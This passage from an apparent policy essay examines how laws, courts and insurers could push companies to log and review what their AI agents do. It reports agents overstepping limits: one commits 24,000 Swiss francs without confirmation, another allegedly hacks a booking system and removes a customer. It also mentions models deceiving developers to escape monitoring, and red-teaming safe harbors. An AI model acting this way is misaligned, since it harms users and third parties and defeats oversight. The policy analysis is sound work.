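| Insurance conditions | Proposals for private contracts | Insured companies |

### When the log is missing

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard for deciding whether a company took enough care. A court would check whether the agent asks for confirmation before high-risk actions, shows how uncertain its advice is, regularly checks that it is still pursuing the user's goal, and keeps a log that nobody can alter unnoticed. If the log is missing or the company designed it to record only what suits the company, the court could draw an adverse inference or shift the burden of proof, so that the company rather than the injured person would have to show what the agent did.

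In one of Yao's examples, a man asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. He eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros. To decide who was responsible, a court would use the log to check whether the user had set a goal, whether the agent's steps connected that goal to the payment, whether the payment was within the agent's permissions, and whether anyone confirmed it. Without a log, whoever has the burden of proof will probably lose, and Yao wants that burden to fall on the party that controlled the logging.

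This would make it much riskier not to keep a log. Rule 37(e), which governs lost electronic evidence in US federal courts, doesn't cover records that never existed, but Yao's standard would treat a missing log as evidence of defective design. In the worked example of the refund agent, looking became cheaper once a company without logs had more than a 41% chance of paying, and a shifted burden could plausibly push the chance above that. But this only applies to claims that reach a court, so it doesn't help customers who lost £85 each and never sue.

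A company could satisfy the standard by storing every log entry and reading none, though it would still have some reason to read them because an opponent may do so later. It could also let its vendor control the logging, which would shift the burden to the vendor. This isn't bad for injured people, because the vendor then has a reason to keep good records, but the deployer still doesn't learn what its agent is doing.

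The proposal is hardest to defend when the log is missing for an innocent reason. A small shop may have bought an agent with no logging feature, or deleted its logs because privacy law told it not to keep customers' messages. Treating the gap as the shop's own defective design seems harsh, though the shop could still meet the shifted burden with order records, emails or a test of the same agent. The standard would seem fair if courts asked only for records that a business of that size could reasonably have kept, such as the date, decision and reason for each refusal. Courts have yet to try it, and Yao describes the work as a proposal about how liability should fall, not a finding about how judges decide.

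### Finding your own violation

Texas has gone further than any other rule in the table to protect deployers that look. Under the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, the state's attorney general can't win a case against a company that discovered its violation in one of these ways:

- feedback from a developer, a deployer or anyone else who believes a violation occurred
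- testing, including adversarial testing, in which people try to make the system misbehave
- following guidelines from state agencies
- an internal review, if the company substantially complies with a recognized risk-management framework, such as the one for generative AI from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)

The last condition matters for agents because reading their logs every Friday is an internal review. A company that relies on that review gets the protection only if it also follows a framework, which isn't required of a company that runs a single adversarial test.

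Oddly, the self-discovery defense doesn't require a company to fix the violation it finds. A separate section gives companies 60 days to cure a violation after the attorney general notifies them in writing. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* explains that a company using that section must document the cure and update its policies to prevent any further violations. The daily penalty for a continuing violation is between $2,000 and $40,000. If a company finds a violation and leaves it running for 30 days, it could owe between $60,000 and $1.2 million without the self-discovery defense, but nothing on a literal reading of that defense.

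Unlike the EPA's discount for polluters, it also sets no deadline and doesn't require the company to find the problem before the authorities do. A customer's complaint seems to count as "feedback", so a company could ignore its agent until somebody complains and then claim to have discovered the violation. A sensible court would probably resist this, perhaps by treating anything that happens after the discovery as a new violation. The legislature could settle this by requiring a prompt repair.

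The defense may not change behavior much, because the Texas law prohibits so little. Its main rules for private companies concern intent. For example, a company may not deploy AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and worse results for one group are not enough by themselves to prove that intent. Suppose a lender tests its AI and finds that it scores women lower than men. The lender probably hasn't violated the Texas law, so it has little need of the defense, except to stop the attorney general from arguing that it knew about the gap and carried on. It has more to fear from a discrimination claim under another law, where the test result could still be used against it because the defense applies only to cases brought by the attorney general.

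The attorney general's power to investigate gives companies no incentive to examine their systems either. After a complaint, the office can ask for any metrics the company uses to evaluate its system, any limitations it knows of, and an outline of its monitoring. A company that measures nothing has very little to send, and the law sets no penalty for having nothing to report.

Colorado's 2024 AI law had a tighter version of this defense, for companies that discovered and cured a violation through feedback they had encouraged, adversarial testing or internal review. According to the insurance publisher IRMI, they also had to comply with a recognized risk framework. *SB 189* (Rice, 2026) compares that law with its replacement and shows that the defense disappeared along with deployers' duties to assess their systems every year, take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and tell the attorney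 general when they discovered it. The replacement therefore removed both the duty to look for problems and some protection for companies that found and cured them.

Colorado's governor signed the replacement for the Colorado AI Act on 14 May 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), it takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) mostly requires companies to tell people that software influenced a decision about them, explain a bad outcome, and offer a human review where commercially reasonable. If the attorney general thinks a violation can be cured, the company has 60 days after being notified to cure it, but the attorney general doesn't have to offer this to a company that violated the law knowingly or repeatedly. This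 arrangement expires in 2030.

The exception for knowing violations could leave a company that checks its software worse off than one that doesn't. Suppose two employers use software to sort CVs, and each fails to send 500 rejected applicants the required explanation. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* puts the maximum penalty at $20,000 per violation, so if each missing explanation counts separately, each employer could owe $10 million. The first employer's staff find the problem in March and take until May to fix it. The second employer never checks. The attorney general hears about both in April. The second employer gets 60 days to send the explanations and pays nothing, but the first may not get that time because it already knew about the problem.

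The US Chamber of Commerce has asked for a change to Colorado's draft rules on automated decision-making that would make companies less reluctant to look for mistakes. The state's attorney general published the draft in October 2026 and promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw (2026), writing for the Chamber in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects that this promise is not binding and wants "knowing" and "repeated" to mean systemic or uncorrected noncompliance, not isolated errors. Business groups usually ask for lighter rules, and this change would excuse some careless companies. But a company that found and corrected a mistake would no longer be worse off than one that hadn't looked, which is most of what the old defense achieved.

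Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* argues that losing the defenses matters less than it seems, because the new duties are clear enough that companies won't need the defenses. That is a good argument about notices, but it doesn't cover bias, which Colorado now leaves to its ordinary discrimination laws. A Colorado employer that tests its CV sorter for bias creates evidence for a discrimination claim and gets no protection for having tested.

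Two of the new provisions do favor record-keeping. Deployers must keep compliance records for three years, although they could probably do so without recording how the software scored each applicant. And in a discrimination case, the court must divide fault between the developer and the deployer. An employer with good logs can show that it was using the software as intended when the software went wrong. The employer also can't use its contract to shift liability for its own discrimination to the developer, so it still has a reason to care how the software performs.

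### Confidential incident reports

California's SB 53 requires developers of the largest AI models to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These incidents include deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. According to the governor's office at the signing, New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred.

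California keeps the reports out of its public records. This protects a developer from embarrassment more than from liability, because the attorney general can still act on an incident and an injured person can still ask for the developer's files in a lawsuit.

The federal Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act offers much more. It will require companies such as power suppliers and banks to report serious cyberattacks to the government within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one occurred. Regulators may not punish a company based on information they obtained solely through its report. Nobody can use the report, or any document created only to prepare it, as evidence in court. These protections don't cover the original logs. A similar rule for AI agents would make it safer for a company to write down why something went wrong, which lawyers now often discourage.

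A company could abuse this by claiming that it wrote its whole investigation only for the report. Injured people might then get the raw log but no explanation of it. They would lose less than it seems, though, because a lawyer can often keep the same analysis confidential under privilege anyway, and then the government doesn't see it either. The trade seems worth making as long as the logs themselves stay available.

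These laws do less to make companies look for incidents. In California, the deadline runs from the day the developer discovers the incident, and a developer that monitors its models badly discovers fewer of them. The cyber law is a little better because its deadline starts when a company reasonably believes an incident has occurred. NASA's reporting program for pilots is better still because its deadline starts when the pilot knew or should have known of the mistake. Lawmakers could easily copy that wording into an AI law.

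A bigger limitation is that the AI laws bind developers of the most powerful models and hardly any deployers. The refund retailer, for example, has no reporting duty under either law. Extending the duty to every business with an agent would probably overwhelm officials with trivial reports, the problem Takáts described in banking. Trout and colleagues would instead have the government require disclosure only of severe AI incidents, and have NIST run a voluntary, anonymized database for the rest, modeled on NASA's program.

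The database would be useful to people who already want to share what they know. But pilots who report a mistake to NASA also get immunity from fines, and they know a controller may have seen it. A retailer whose customers haven't noticed anything gains nothing by reporting, even anonymously.

### Immunity in exchange for disclosure

Some proposals would give AI companies much broader protection. The Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced in June 2025, would cover AI that professionals such as doctors and lawyers use in their work. If a developer published documents describing how its system works, how it performs and where it fails, and kept them up to date, clients and patients couldn't sue it over the system's errors. The developer would lose this immunity for recklessness or deliberate misconduct. The professional would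 remain responsible for checking the system's advice.

Suppose an AI system misreads a scan and the doctor relies on it. Under the bill, the developer would be immune if it had published the required documents, and the patient would have to sue the doctor. The developer therefore has less to lose by admitting known weaknesses, since the admission helps earn its immunity. The doctor also has a strong reason to check the system's reading.

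But the bill also gives developers a reason not to look for more weaknesses. A developer that has published an honest list of the five weaknesses it knows about gains little by looking for a sixth, which it would then have to disclose. It could also publish a vague list that covers everything and helps nobody. Supporters can answer that doctors would choose systems with better documentation, so developers would compete to test their systems. That may be true of large hospitals with technical staff, but it seems optimistic for a family doctor or a small law firm. The bill would be stronger if it tied the immunity to how thoroughly the developer had tested its system, as well as to what it had published.

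AI companies also asked for an exemption from liability in 2026, and the Treasury secretary refused. Under the earlier formula, a simple exemption would not have led companies to monitor their agents. An exempt company pays no penalty whether it monitors or not. Its logs can no longer expose it to liability, but monitoring still costs money and saves it nothing in penalties. It would monitor only for its own reasons, such as protecting its reputation or catching errors that cost it money. An exemption makes sense only if a company has to do something demanding to earn it.

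### Letting other people look

A "safe harbor" can also protect outsiders. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) points out that AI companies' terms of use often forbid testing that reveals dangerous flaws. A researcher who tries to make a chatbot misbehave may lose their account or be sued. The paper proposes that companies promise not to sue people or suspend their accounts for testing in good faith, provided they follow the rules for disclosing flaws.

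This helps because a researcher might find a problem before the company does, and the company isn't excused for anything the researcher finds. Polluters and pilots seem to report themselves mainly when they expect others to reveal what happened, and a deployer that expects researchers to test its agent has more reason to test it first. A researcher could pose as a customer of the kitchen retailer, ask to return a kettle bought 41 days earlier and compare the answer with the Christmas promise. This test takes five minutes and doesn't require the retailer's log.

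Criminals might call themselves researchers to get this protection. Longpre and colleagues would limit it to people who act in good faith and disclose responsibly, and they suggest that independent institutions could vouch for researchers so that companies needn't trust everyone who applies. A more serious problem is that outsiders can test only agents that deal with the public, not those that merge customer records or sort invoices on a company's internal systems. Companies could also promise protection and then define good faith so narrowly that few people would dare to rely on it.

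### Strict liability and the argument in Europe

A man in Australia asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer from the class. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* uses the case to show how urgent the question of liability has become. If that customer sued, should it matter whether anyone had been careless?

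In a negligence case, a log may decide the outcome by showing that the reviewer was careless. Under strict liability, the reviewer's care doesn't matter, so the log can hurt the company only by showing that its agent caused the harm. If the victim already knows that, as the customer removed from the fitness class soon would, the log adds almost no risk, and the company might as well read it and prevent the next incident. If nobody knows about the harm, the log is still dangerous to the company, for the reasons Arlen gave. Strict liability should therefore work well for agents that break into booking systems but badly for agents that quietly refuse refunds.

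American courts may not adopt strict liability anyway. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that judges who think AI benefits society probably won't hold its makers strictly liable under current law. Injured people would then have to prove negligence while the norms for reasonable practice are still emerging. Calo thinks negligence liability can still push companies toward better testing, as it has in computer security. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel, adds that courts can sometimes infer fault without internal data, as they might if a self-driving car ran a red light.

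Lior's point matters for deployers' incentives as well as for victims. When a court can infer fault from the event itself, a company gains nothing by not keeping a log, and a good log may be its only way to show that it took care.

The usual complaint about strict liability is that it would make useful technology too expensive. A company that has to pay for every accident may not use an agent even where the agent is safer than a tired employee. The reply is that somebody bears the cost of the accident under either rule, and the company can insure against it more easily than the person it hurt. This reply is weaker if the company can avoid paying. A deployer could put its agents in a subsidiary with no assets, or hire a small vendor that would go bankrupt after one large claim. Strict liability would need compulsory insurance, or something like it, to prevent this.

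The European Commission proposed an AI liability directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the centrist parties that support the Commission's president disagreed about liability when the European Parliament debated AI on 22 October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese member from the Socialists and Democrats, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone would hold the manufacturer liable. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member from the center-right, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act.

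Van Sparrentak's comparison is persuasive, but the new Product Liability Directive already treats software makers much like the makers of chargers. The withdrawn directive would instead have helped people who had to prove fault, including fault by a company that had only used the AI. A court could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system. If the company refused, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care, unless the company proved otherwise.

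A rejected job applicant suing an employer over its CV sorter could have used this presumption, but can't use the one for defective products. The withdrawn directive was therefore more relevant to the problem of deployers who keep few records than the rule for defective products is. But it covered only evidence that a company had at its disposal, so an employer that had never kept a log could have argued that it had nothing to disclose.

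The charger example doesn't adequately answer Kokalari's objection. Companies do face many overlapping rules, and a second set of duties could produce more paperwork than safety. But the AI Act's logging duties for high-risk systems don't start until December 2027, and the Act doesn't give injured people a right to compensation. A presumption about evidence would give companies a reason to perform the Act's existing duties without adding new daily ones. The debate by itself changed nothing, because only the Commission can formally propose such a law.

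### Keeping the log out of the company's hands

Yao notes a conflict of interest in any system that relies on logs, because the company most likely to be sued also controls the main evidence. One solution is for an independent custodian to keep a copy of the logs. The retailer's vendor could send each entry to the custodian as the agent works, and the custodian would release it only to the retailer or under a court order.

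A cheaper version would send the custodian a short code, called a hash, instead of a copy of the log. Software could compute the hash from the day's log every midnight. Changing a single entry would change the hash, so the retailer couldn't edit the January refusals in March without being caught. The hash reveals nothing about the customers, which should satisfy most privacy objections. It can't restore a deleted log, but it proves that there was one. A hash would have settled whether the cruise line's missing body-camera footage had ever existed.

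Both versions work by making the log harder to lose, but they don't reduce the burden of reading it. A company has more reason to read its own copy first if it knows that a readable copy will survive and that an opponent may obtain it. The hash gives the company less reason to look, since it can still delete the entries and accept the consequences.

The easiest way to cheat is to control what goes into the log. A deployer could send the custodian an accurate record of the time and result of each action but leave out the reasons. Standard formats, which Yao considers a practical necessity, would help. It would also help if the vendor's software sent the entries directly, so that the deployer couldn't choose what to include.

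Storing full copies is harder because a custodian that holds the logs of 1,000 companies is an attractive target for hackers, and one break-in could expose millions of customers. The custodian could store the logs encrypted while each company keeps its own key, and courts could order a company to unlock its logs. A company might claim to have lost its key, but a judge would see through that much more easily than a claim that no log ever existed. The hash is probably enough for most office agents, while storing full copies makes more sense for agents that move large sums or control equipment.

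Arbel and colleagues propose digital certificates that would tie an AI agent's actions to its owner, and compare them to the rules that make banks identify their customers. If every action carried a certificate, a courier whose system an agent had entered could trace the action to an owner even if the owner had kept no log. Owners would find it harder to hide, so they would have more reason to check what their agents do. The certificates would not help the kettle customers, who already know which company refused them but are unaware that the refusal was wrong.

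### What an insurer can ask for

Insurers could require most of this without waiting for legislation. They already have some leverage. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which more than 90% of business leaders wanted insurance tailored to advanced AI. They recommend that insurers test a company's agents before selling it a policy, use the scores to set the price, and encourage or require further tests while the policy runs. After a serious incident, the insurer could refuse to settle a major claim until the company provided a structured forensic report, which would be hard to produce without logs.

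That would make it expensive not to look. Yao similarly suggests that insurers charge less for agents with good logs and safeguards. Testing by the insurer also avoids the "classification risk" in Bajtelsmit and Thistle's model, where a company chooses not to find out whether its agent is dangerous because its costs would rise if it were. If the insurer tests every company's agents, no company can buy cover at the average price by staying ignorant.

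Insurers have changed whole industries before. American insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the new dangers of electricity. Trout and colleagues also describe the Closed Claims Project, which pooled data from medical malpractice claims and used it to improve practice. They credit it with helping to reduce deaths sharply while making insurance easier to get. The project is encouraging because malpractice files are the kind of evidence that defendants would like to keep private. It used claims that had already closed, when the files could do the defendants less harm.

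Companies can avoid an insurer's conditions by choosing an insurer that asks fewer questions, or by going without cover. The first is quite likely while the market is young, because an insurer that demands full logs may lose customers to one that accepts a short questionnaire. Trout and colleagues therefore want the industry to coordinate on standards, and regulators could help by making insurers state whether their older policies cover AI.

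Forensic reports also worry lawyers, because people suing the company may be able to get them. A company might accept a smaller settlement from its insurer to avoid writing one. Protecting these reports as the federal cyber law protects reports to the government would remove much of that fear.

Another of Trout and colleagues' recommendations could discourage deployers from investigating. More than 80% of deployments depend on three model providers, so a single fault could produce thousands of claims at once. They suggest that insurers exclude such risks for now, including losses from failures at those providers. Suppose the refund agent sends customers' records to strangers and the retailer doesn't know why. The insurer pays if the investigation finds that the retailer's own settings were at fault, but not if it finds that the provider's model was. The retailer therefore has good reason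 not to investigate very hard, and an insurer that wants an honest report would have to cover both causes or pay for the investigation itself.
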